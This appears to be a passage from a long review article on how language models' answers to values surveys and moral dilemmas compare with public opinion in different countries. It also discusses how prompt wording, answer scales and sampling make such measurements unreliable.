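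The averages also hide large differences between countries. For Jordan, GPT-4o's distance fell from 4.10, one of the worst matches, to 0.36, a very good one. For Finland, it rose from 0.20, almost exactly the average Finn's answers, when the prompt didn't mention the country to 2.43 when GPT-4o was told to answer as a Finn. Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra showed much the same change, and Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

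This counts against a simple version of the idea that the model resembles Westerners. If GPT-4o's default answers came from a good grasp of what people in Finland think, asking it to answer as a Finn should have barely changed them. It seems more likely that its default answers fell near Finland's on two axes by coincidence. Alternatively, the prompt may have produced a caricature. A model that answered as a Finn more secular and tolerant than most would also end up far from the Finnish average.

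Work in progress at Atari's laboratory suggests the opposite about which countries are hard for models to imitate. Atari told MacAndrew that models asked about moral values in the United States, Belgium or Germany are mostly right, though they sometimes overestimate how much people there care about others and about equality, while their answers for Egypt and Turkey are systematically wrong. The questions may explain the difference from the Jordanian result. Several of the ten items on the map concern God, authority, abortion and homosexuality, and on those a crude stereotype of a religious country gets close to the national average, but it is less useful for estimating how much weight Egyptians give to caring for others.

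### Beyond Sweden

In June 2026, *The Economist* gave the WVS questionnaire to 25 models from American, Chinese and European companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and plotted them on the cultural map. According to the Italian newspaper Il Post's account of the test, *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), all but one of the models were in the right half of the map, where self-expression values prevail. Two, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash, were beyond Sweden, the country farthest in that direction. No model reflected the values of Latin American or African countries.

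Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech report on the same test, adds that the questions were in English and that OpenAI's models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country in the survey. It quotes *The Economist* as saying that the models are often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed.

Talkie, a model trained only on texts published before 1931, was the exception. It was more conservative and less secular than the other models, but less traditional than the Latin American and African countries. Grok 4.2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the most conservative model in the test according to Il Post, but it was still on the self-expression side.

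The test extends the earlier findings to companies in China and France and to models released two years after GPT-4o. It also places some models outside the range of national averages, whereas Tao and colleagues had found most of theirs next to a European country. The two newspapers give no coordinates or margins of error, so it isn't clear how far beyond Sweden the leading models were, or whether wording the questions differently would have put them back within the range of national averages.

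Being more extreme than every country is also less remarkable than it sounds, because a country's position is an average over people who disagree, and disagreement pulls an average away from the ends of the scale. Suppose 80% of a country's people rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10 and the other 20% rate it at 3. The national average is 8.6. A model that always answers 10 is above that average, although it gives the same answer as 80% of the population.

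### Westerners or a position of their own

The same objection applies to the outlier finding in *Which Humans?*. Atari and colleagues compared GPT with 65 national averages, not with individuals, and most of the variation in values is within countries. Some of the 94,278 respondents may differ from every national average on the third and fourth components in the same way GPT does. If most of them were graduates in Amsterdam or Boston, "Western" would be a fair description of the model, as long as it meant a particular kind of Westerner. If no respondent gave similar answers, the model would be an outlier among individuals as well as countries. None of these studies compared models with individual respondents, although the WVS publishes the individual answers needed to do so.

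Qi and colleagues mention a more radical view from Boelaert and colleagues, that models answer in idiosyncratic patterns which don't match any group of people. The strong form of this view is hard to reconcile with how regular the results are. If models answered arbitrarily, there would be no reason for their answers to be closer to those of rich countries than poor ones, and Atari, Tao and *The Economist* would have been unlikely to place different models in the same broad region of the map using different sets of questions. A weaker form fits better, in which the answers follow a pattern that overlaps with Western opinion more than with any other but also has features that no population shares.

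DeepSeek's 2026 results may be an example. Newstream reports that DeepSeek was the most secular model in the test, and Il Post reports that DeepSeek V3.2 took unusually conservative positions on abortion, same-sex marriage and gun control in the United States. If both reports refer to the same version, the model was secular to a degree found in no country, yet expressed views that secular Westerners mostly reject.

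On balance, the evidence suggests that the models' answers differ from every country's but are closest to those of rich, mostly Western countries. The evidence is stronger on which people the models differ from than on which they resemble. Jordan and Libya are far from every GPT model on the map, and Ethiopia and Pakistan are far from GPT across 262 variables. The nearest countries vary by study. They are the United States and Uruguay in one, and Finland, Sweden, Australia or the Netherlands in another, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues' comparison of R1 with a worldwide average of human answers is likewise stronger evidence of whom the model differs from than of whom it resembles.

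Under either reading, the models' default answers are far from public opinion in Amman. The distinction matters more in the United States. Americans are much less accepting of homosexuality and abortion than Swedes are, so a model whose answers are as accepting as Swedes' views, or more so, also differs from a large part of the American public. A developer who thought the skew was simply American would miss this and conclude that a chatbot's answers already matched the values of users in Ohio.

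## Moral dilemmas, moral norms and personal advice

The surveys behind these comparisons mix moral questions with others about trust, politics and the economy, so a model could look Western because of its answers about petitions or free markets even if its moral judgments were quite different from Western ones. Other researchers have isolated moral judgment by asking models whether particular acts are justifiable, whom a runaway car should kill, and how to handle family problems.

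### Judging divorce and abortion country by country

Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested whether models that had learned mainly from English text could tell how people in a given country judge an act. This is a test of cultural knowledge, because the prompt concerns a country's norm and not the model's own view. They compared two versions of a sentence, such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is always justifiable" and "In Egypt getting a divorce is never justifiable". They repeated this with five pairs of opposites, including "right" and "wrong", and averaged the results:

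score = (1/5) Σ log [P(approving ending) / P(disapproving ending)].

A positive score means that the model gives approval the higher probability on average.

Ramezani and Xu correlated the scores with WVS respondents' average ratings of 19 acts in 55 countries. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, reached r = 0.41. With no country in the prompt, it reached 0.85 on 100 statements rated by English-speaking online workers. Part of that difference is not cultural, since many of the 100 statements were about matters such as killing, on which people agree almost everywhere.

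Naming the country also contributed little to the 0.41 correlation. When the prompt named no country, GPT-3's scores still correlated at 0.35 with the WVS ratings, so most of the agreement came from telling widely condemned acts from more accepted ones. For the largest GPT-2 model, naming the country lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.23 to 0.21. Wording made a bigger difference, as GPT-3's correlation fell to 0.08 when the sentence began "People in Egypt believe" instead of "In Egypt".

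The models were more accurate for rich Western countries than for the rest. Relative to its other scores, GPT-3 rated abortion, casual sex, political violence and wife-beating as too acceptable in the other countries. It rated homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage as too unacceptable in rich Western countries. A simple liberal bias would not produce both errors. The errors about sexual matters make countries look more alike than they are, while the errors about violence look more like a stereotype of poor countries. Ramezani and Xu could not tell whether the training text lacked material on the other countries' norms or contained mostly outsiders' descriptions of them.

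They then fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on sentences built from individual survey answers, such as "A person in the United States believes stealing property is not justifiable". To test whether the model had learned more than those answers, they left part of the WVS data out of training and measured the correlation on that part.

| Left out of training | Correlation before | Correlation after | English-speakers' norms after (0.80 before) |
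|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of country–act pairs | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 11 whole countries | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 4 whole acts | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

A model that has learned how dozens of countries rate divorce can make a decent guess about one more without knowing anything about it, which makes the result for unseen countries less surprising. The model had more difficulty with acts it had never seen. Fine-tuning also made it match the English-speaking workers' ratings less closely, and the gap between Western and other countries did not close. It is unclear whether a larger model's match with those ratings would also worsen, since this one had only 117 million parameters, far fewer than the models in later fine-tuning experiments.

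Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, repeated the test on more than twenty models, and the results varied widely. The correlation with the WVS ratings was 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B but only 0.04 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. It was −0.33 for Llama 2 70B, which tended to favour the acts people condemn. The researchers report substantially higher correlations for GPT-4o and conclude that larger models and instruction tuning help, although Llama 3.3 70B is both large and instruction-tuned. Some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from the method, because they asked it for a number directly when they couldn't obtain its word probabilities.

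Training on more languages doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) reports that models made most topics look more acceptable, and more widely agreed on, than surveys show, and that multilingual models were not convincingly better.

### The same questions in each country's languages

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for its own judgments without naming a country. They asked it 13 questions about what is justifiable, in the languages that WVS and European Values Study interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. Where interviewers had used several languages, they weighted each language by its share of the interviews, so Kenya's score gives 86% weight to the English answers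 and 14% to the Swahili ones.

The model's answers varied with the language, but the differences didn't follow language families. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. This fits the GlobalOpinionQA result that translating the questions didn't bring a model's answers closer to local opinion.

Vicario and colleagues then measured how far apart each pair of countries was:

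d = √[(1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²],

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two countries' average answers to question i. They did this once with the survey answers and once with the model's. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were generally closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. Within each group, the distances stayed much the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language.

Some of this compression follows from the design. No prompt named a country, so two countries with the same language get the same answers, whatever their people think. Brazil and Portugal come out identical, and Kenya comes out close to Australia. The design can't explain a similar change for countries such as Thailand or Turkey, whose survey languages aren't shared with any Western country. A comparison limited to such countries would be more convincing.

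The compression came mainly from questions about homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. In every language, the model's answers to these questions stayed near the range of WEIRD countries. In their results section, Vicario and colleagues describe the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries, but in their discussion they imply that it is more permissive. The discussion must be right if the answers do cluster in the WEIRD range, because WEIRD populations are more accepting in the surveys.

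On other subjects, the model's answers did not lean towards Western views in this way. Its judgments of tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging were harsher than the public's in most countries, Western or not. Its judgments of political violence were more lenient than those of survey respondents and varied more between countries.

### Runaway cars in 107 languages

In the Moral Machine experiment, website visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned the experiment into MultiTP, a test for language models. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented each scenario with its two options in both orders. To discourage refusals,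 they wrote the start of the reply and had the model complete it by naming who should be saved.

For each of 19 models, they recorded how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. With mₖ for the model's share on each of the six and hₖ for the human share, the misalignment score is

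MIS = √[Σₖ (hₖ − mₖ)²].

The score runs from 0 to √6 (about 2.45), and lower is better. Llama 3.1 70B did best with 0.55, GPT-4 scored 0.81, and GPT-4o mini did worst with 1.45.

A coin toss would have scored better than GPT-4o mini. It would spare each side half the time, so it would differ from the human share by at most 0.5 on each of the six, and its misalignment could be at most √(6 × 0.25), or 1.22. GPT-4o mini did worse because it nearly always chose the same side, for example humans over pets every time, while people's choices varied. As with GlobalOpinionQA, a model can agree with the majority and still score poorly.

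Jin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a language's number of speakers and a model's misalignment with people in that language (−0.07 to 0.09 across models). Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, so English speakers didn't get the best match. A world map of this model's scores showed no strong link with development either, whereas GPT's similarity to a country in *Which Humans?* rose steeply with wealth and development. Jin and colleagues' results don't support the reading in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review that counts Moral Machine studies of language models as evidence of a Western-centric bias.

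They don't rule out a Western skew, though. The number of speakers is a poor measure of how Western a language is, since Bengali has far more speakers than Swedish. A model that doesn't understand a scenario and picks at random can also score better than one that understands it and always sides with the majority, so poor comprehension in a language with little training text could be mistaken for agreement with its speakers.

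Some results suggest that something like this happened. Llama 3.1 70B spared animals more often in a group of 24 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Somali and Maori, than in the others. It seems at least as likely that the model followed the scenarios less well in these languages as that their speakers care more about pets. The other groups don't match cultural divisions. English is in one with Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and German is in another with Persian and Swahili.

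### Advice about marriage, parents and managers

Many people ask chatbots what to do about their families. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, used ten invented problems that end with "What should I do?" In one, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career. In others, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need help, a family presses for an arranged marriage, and an employee believes a manager is making a harmful mistake.

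Jeripity Venkata sent the problems to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if from users from ten countries. The messages were in English or the local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India", and drew 840 replies. Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and their ratings correlated at 0.58. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a benchmark from the average rating. Each benchmark came from one country's answers to a supposedly related WVS question.

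On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the benchmark. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Claude and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.02 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and each differed from Gemini by about 0.3. Nigeria had the largest gap, at 1.85. Japan was the only country where the advice was less individualist than the benchmark, by 0.43. Jeripity Venkata takes this as evidence of an outdated stereotype of Japan.

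These gaps are weaker evidence than the statistics suggest, because the benchmark has serious problems. Jeripity Venkata states that 1 and 5 are the ends of each question's answer scale. Yet on the question about authority, China's benchmark is exactly 1.00 and Mexico's exactly 5.00, which would mean that every respondent in China gave one extreme answer and every respondent in Mexico gave the other. More likely, 1 and 5 mark the lowest and highest countries. If so, the benchmark only ranks countries against each other, whereas a 3 from the judges means balanced advice, so the difference between the two scores isn't a meaningful distance.

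The scaling also produces part of the result for Japan. Japan's benchmark is 5.00 for four of the ten problems, so no advice on those could be more individualist than the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata checked the Japanese result by leaving out three problems about marriage and gender, and the reversal grew to 0.48. But that calculation still included two of the four problems with a benchmark of 5.00. The benchmark for the marriage problems may also not concern divorce. Jeripity Venkata takes it from question 45 of the WVS, but Vicario and colleagues list the divorce question for the same wave as number 185.

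The ratings themselves don't depend on the benchmark. For the nine countries other than the United States, the table shows ratings for users who wrote in English and named the country. The American users didn't name a country.

| User's country | Average rating of the advice | Average survey benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.40 | 3.38 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.52 |
| Brazil | 4.02 | 2.98 |
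| Russia | 3.85 | 2.73 |
| Nigeria | 3.78 | 1.94 |
| South Korea | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| China | 3.50 | 2.55 |
| Mexico | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| Japan | 3.50 | 4.07 |
| India | 3.05 | 2.08 |

All ten ratings are above the midpoint, though India's is only just above it. The models did adapt to the user, since their advice to Indians was much less individualist than their advice to Germans. But part of that difference could come from the judges, because their instructions named the user's country and they may have rated similar replies differently for an Indian and a German.

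The choice of language had a small effect once the country was known. Using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points less individualist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference.

The wording of the problems probably raised the ratings everywhere. Jeripity Venkata describes the problems as symmetrical, but the student who wants to leave a degree course is failing and feels "suffocated every day", and the person whose family opposes therapy has a doctor's recommendation for it. Someone with collectivist values might well give the same advice as the models. Nobody asked people in the ten countries what they would advise, so the audit can't show how far the models' advice is from local advice.

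### From stated judgments to advice

The models' survey answers and their advice match most closely on sex, marriage and family. GPT-4o mini's judgments of divorce and abortion stayed near the WEIRD range in every language, and the three newer models tended to favour the individual over the family when users asked about an arranged or unhappy marriage. Ramezani and Xu found that models are less accurate about non-Western norms than Western ones, which would make it hard for a chatbot to adapt its advice to those norms even if its developer wanted it to.

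The dilemmas don't show the same pattern. Differences between models can't fully explain this, because GPT-4o mini was tested on both the survey questions and the car scenarios. Its survey answers were closest to Western opinion, but its misalignment in the car scenarios had almost no relation to a language's number of speakers (r = 0.06). The subject matter may explain some of the difference. Much of the moral disagreement between WEIRD and other societies concerns sex, religion and duties to family, and a choice between an athlete and a large man involves none of these. The choice between young and old is more closely related to them, but the misalignment score combines it with five others.

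No study here asked the same model both kinds of question and checked whether its stated judgments predict its advice. Jeripity Venkata came closest, comparing each country's survey benchmark with the advice its users received. The rank correlations for the three models were between 0.37 and 0.42, and with only ten countries none was significant. The benchmarks also measure the views of people in each country, not the model's stated judgments. A direct test would be to ask a model in each language how justifiable divorce is, then present the unhappy marriage and see whether higher ratings go with more encouragement to leave.

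Moral judgments and personal advice are probably only loosely connected, if at all. A person can consider divorce justifiable and still advise a couple with young children to try again. Advice can also depend heavily on the setting. In the audit, all three models mostly favoured the user's autonomy, but they tended to advise caution when an employee wanted to challenge a manager. This workplace problem was the only one on which their advice was clearly less individualist than the benchmark. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned this from human-resources guides and management forums. If so, a single score for a model's attitude to authority would be of little use in predicting what it tells an employee with a bad manager or a student whose parents chose the wrong degree.

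## How far survey measurements of models can be trusted

Before asking whether a model's survey answers predict its advice, researchers need to know whether it would give the same answers if they reordered the options, asked for a word instead of a number, or opened with a friendlier instruction. If it wouldn't, the results may reflect the questionnaire more than the model. People are sensitive to wording too, and survey researchers have worked hard to limit the effect, but they developed their methods for people, and those methods may not work on models.

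### Answers that follow the letter

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly questionnaire covering sex, health insurance, income and other topics. As in GlobalOpinionQA, they recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer's letter. They repeated the questions with the options in different orders and averaged the results.

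All the models were biased towards the letter A, whichever answer it stood for, and many of the smaller ones rarely chose anything else. When results are averaged over the different orders of the answers, a model that always picks A appears to choose every answer equally often. The averaged answers of models that had only been through pretraining were almost evenly split. Models with further training departed more from an even split, but didn't consistently come closer to the American population's answers in the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

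Researchers disagree about how closely these weaknesses resemble human biases. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, compare them to the biases of human respondents. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that people tend to favour the first option, whereas models favour the option labelled A even when it isn't first.

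A language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even split may be a reasonable answer to a census question. But the team found much the same with the Pew and WVS questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Models were more similar to a country when its people were spread more evenly over the options. A model with no opinions would therefore appear to resemble the countries where people disagree most.

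Random answers can look liberal. On the ten-point abortion question, 30% of a model's random answers would be 8, 9 or 10, while 24% of Americans and 2% of Nigerians choose those numbers.

Some newer models clearly don't answer survey questions at random. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, in thirty wordings. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 every time they gave a usable answer.

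### Reversing the scale

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They examined three assumptions behind earlier studies:

- **Stability:** a model's cultural alignment stays much the same when only the format of the test changes.
- **Extrapolability:** a match with a culture on a few issues predicts a match on others.
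- **Steerability:** a prompt can reliably make a model take on the views of a named culture.

The first test of stability used 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions with four answer options and complete data for 15 countries. It numbered the options in both directions, so 1 meant "very important" in one version and "not at all important" in the other. It also compared asking for the number with asking for the option's full text.

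They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. On a four-point question, one step is 0.33, about three times that. A format change that moved a model's answers one step in the same direction on a third of such questions would therefore shift its average by about as much as countries typically differ.

Other researchers have found similar instability. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou report in *Break the Checkbox* that models gave inconsistent answers when the order of the options changed. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) found that models were less consistent than repeated samples of WVS respondents, particularly in languages other than English.

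Changing the prompt often changes a model's answer to a survey question, but many of the changes are small. In *The Generation Gap* (2024), eight versions of the prompt produced inconsistent answers to 56.3% of World Values Survey questions, but on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on the same option or the one next to it. Shifts this small would rarely turn approval into condemnation, but they can easily change which country a model appears to resemble, because countries' averages are so close together.

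Leaving out the middle option can change a model's answers more than reversing the scale. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again preferred some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

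Khan and colleagues argue that the forced choice largely created the apparent bias. But a forced choice can also reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option hides, and a model may have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that researchers need to state which options GPT-4o had when they make claims about its preferences between nationalities.

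### One answer or a hundred

Some of this instability may come from how researchers collect answers. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Khan and colleagues set it to zero, so the model gave its most probable answer. If a model assigns 51% to one option and 49% to the next, a trivial change of format can reverse that answer while barely changing the probabilities.

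Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, measured how much this choice matters. He asked four small open models 143 WVS questions and calculated the mean squared difference between the models' average answers and those of people in several countries. For comparison, the difference was 0.009 between people in the United States and Britain, and 0.069 between people in Germany and Iran.

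Libovický put the same questions to the same Mistral model, but its measured difference from the United States depended on how he obtained the answers. When the model explained its reasoning before answering and he averaged many random samples, the difference was 0.022, about as large as the difference between some Western countries. When he took only the most probable response, it was 0.188, far larger than the difference between Germany and Iran.

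Libovický found that the estimates stabilized after about 100 samples. Most earlier studies had used between one and ten. Some, including Tao and colleagues' study of GPT models on the cultural map, took the most probable answer.

### The cover-letter test

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences by having the five models judge cover letters rather than answer a questionnaire. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, based on the six cultural dimensions of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The models then judged 100 pairs of letters for each dimension, and the team varied how it asked for the judgment.

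| What changed | Dimensions with a significant shift (p < 0.01) | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 3 of 6 | 0.168, indulgence or restraint |
| A scale of 4, 5 or 6 points | 4 of 6 | 0.088, indulgence or restraint |
| Acting as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 3 of 6 | 0.367, long- or short-term orientation |
| Giving reasons or only a rating | 3 of 6 | 0.770, long- or short-term orientation |

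Khan and colleagues found a significant shift in 13 of the 24 tests. The effect sizes aren't all comparable, because the formula for changes with two versions differed from the one for changes with three. Preferences about power distance (the acceptance of hierarchy) were fairly steady, but those about long-term orientation changed a great deal.

At least one change was less trivial than the paper suggests. The instruction for the hiring manager described "an organization focused on improvement and progress", and the instructions for the other two roles didn't. Changing the role had the largest effect, but part of that effect may be a sensible response to the prompt, since a manager at such an organization might well prefer an applicant who thinks about the long term.

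The test avoids asking a model about its values, but its results are still hard to interpret. A model might prefer a collectivist letter because of its values, because of its estimate of what employers want, or because GPT-4o wrote the collectivist versions better.

### From a few questions to a whole culture

To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues divided 65 countries among the five models and had each model answer Hofstede's 24-question survey as a typical person from each of its countries. They grouped the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, then by their scores on smaller sets of one or more dimensions. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

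The agreement was close to chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 as the team added more. Some of that rise was inevitable, because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on six. The real countries showed the same pattern. Poor extrapolation is therefore not unique to models, and knowing that a country is individualist reveals little about its other scores.

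Khan and colleagues' finding weakens any general claim based on a short questionnaire, such as the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. But they tested whether a few dimensions reproduce the grouping of countries, and didn't directly test whether a model that matches a country on some issues also matches it on others.

Khan and colleagues tested steering on the same 180 questions and 15 countries. One prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that its answers were typical. Software optimized a second prompt using examples of human answers to half of the questions. The researchers then divided the average distance between models and humans by the average distance between countries. The ratio was 6.14 for the first prompt and 1.94 for the second. Even with the second prompt, a country's answers were closer on average to those of other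 countries than to the models' imitations.

The failure is probably smaller than the figure of 6.14 suggests. GlobalOpinionQA contains only percentages for each country, so the human answers were presumably national averages. Suppose country A averages 0.45 on a question and country B averages 0.50, a difference of 0.05. A model that must choose 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1 can't get closer than 0.17 to country B. Even a model that imitated country B perfectly would be more than three times as far from it as country A is.

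In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told five American and five Chinese models to imitate an average person from each of 20 countries when answering Hofstede's survey, and repeated this in all 20 countries' main languages. The models gave the countries similar scores, near the middle of the scale on nearly every dimension, while the countries' real scores were much further apart.

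India seemed to be the best-matched country, but only because its real scores are near the global average, much like Chile's in Liu and colleagues' study. To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues calculated a deviation ratio:

deviation ratio = (country's distance from the global average) / (model's distance from the country).

Under this formula, a model that gave the global average for every country would score exactly 1, so 1 can serve as a baseline, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. The United States scored 1.99, Germany 1.13, Japan 1.03, and India and Spain 1.02. The other 15 countries scored below 1, with China at 0.87 and Bangladesh lowest at 0.59. For three quarters of the countries, the models did worse on average than this baseline, which ignores the country named in the prompt.

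Hofstede's scoring may have produced part of the bunching. Each score depends on differences between answers, such as how much more important one feature of a job is than another. A model that rates almost everything "very important" gets differences close to zero, whatever country it is imitating. The middle scores could mean that the models portray every country as moderate, or that they give similar answers to most questions.

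### Twelve models on a noisy map

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Their thirty wordings combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with three tones. The standard tone only introduced the question, the friendly one invited honest thoughts, and the combative one demanded a direct answer. They also asked each question ten times with one fixed wording and different random seeds, which determine a model's random choices.

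For each model m and question q, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR(m, q) = [σ_seed(m, q) + σ_prompt(m, q)] / σ_culture(q).

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across wordings. The last term is the standard deviation of the twelve models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%), and the highest was 5.56.

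| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular | Median ratio | Ratios above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
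| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | – | – | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

The positions were measured using the standard tone. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, more than half of GPT-4o's distance from Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved the models further towards self-expression and secular values.

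Wording affected the reliability of individual questions too. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often wouldn't answer the survey's own question. With that phrase, the median ratio was 1.45, the highest of the ten questions. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they went back to asking how important God is.

The ratio is easy to misread because its "signal" is the spread between models, not between countries. Suppose every model rates homosexuality at about 9 out of 10, their averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each model's total noise is 0.4. The ratio is 1.33, so every model fails, even though all of them are plainly far from public opinion in Nigeria. If the countries' averages had a standard deviation of 2, dividing the noise by that instead would give 0.2. A high ratio therefore means that the question can't be used to distinguish the models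 from one another, and they may still all give Western answers.

Nguyen and Ahmad also add the two kinds of noise together. They call this conservative, but it raises the ratio and makes more pairs fail. The usual formula for independent errors takes the square root of the sum of their squares. Applying it to their published figures leaves about 37 pairs, just under a third, with a ratio above 1.

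The ratio also concerns a single answer, and an average over many wordings is much steadier. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic effect such as tone, so the 2.41-unit shift is a more serious problem for the map than the 49 pairs.

### Models that could not be placed

Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT have no position because the calculation needs an answer to all ten questions. Llama gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion in any of the thirty wordings, and AceGPT gave none about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this to safety training, which would make models avoid the topics on which cultures differ most. But they count any answer their software couldn't read as a refusal, so some of AceGPT's missing answers may have been in the wrong format.

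AceGPT's developers trained it further on Arabic text to serve Arabic speakers. If such training shifts a model's values, AceGPT's answers should be closer to those of Arab countries. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in the missing answer with a neutral value, which put the model at about (0.5, 1.5), near East Asian and Eastern European countries but not near any in the Middle East or North Africa. They take this as evidence against a simple training-data explanation of the skew.

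The evidence on AceGPT is weak because the model gave a usable answer about God in only 4 of 30 wordings, about happiness in 6 and about abortion in 9. The questions were also all in English, so the study can't show how the model would have answered in Arabic.

### Steady answers and valid ones

A model's answer may not measure a value even if it never changes. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their noise-to-signal ratio tests only reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated), not validity (whether it measures what it is meant to). GPT-4o mini's answers on homosexuality have a ratio of zero, but that doesn't show how the model would reply to a teenager who is afraid to come out to religious parents.

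Libovický found that even when models' average answers match people's, their answers to different questions don't correlate in the same way. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation for every pair of questions and measured how much the overall pattern differed. The distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between countries and about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and countries.

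In most of his set-ups, the models' answers were more tightly linked than people's. The Mistral model that came so close to the American averages had a distance of 1.62 from the American pattern, so it did not reproduce the mixture of opinions that Americans hold.

Some researchers therefore want models to answer in ordinary writing instead of choosing from fixed options. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment when models didn't have to pick an option, and *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* proposes identifying values in longer texts. But a person or a model then has to label the values, as in Anthropic's study of real conversations, and the labeling introduces its own errors.

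### A direction without an exact position

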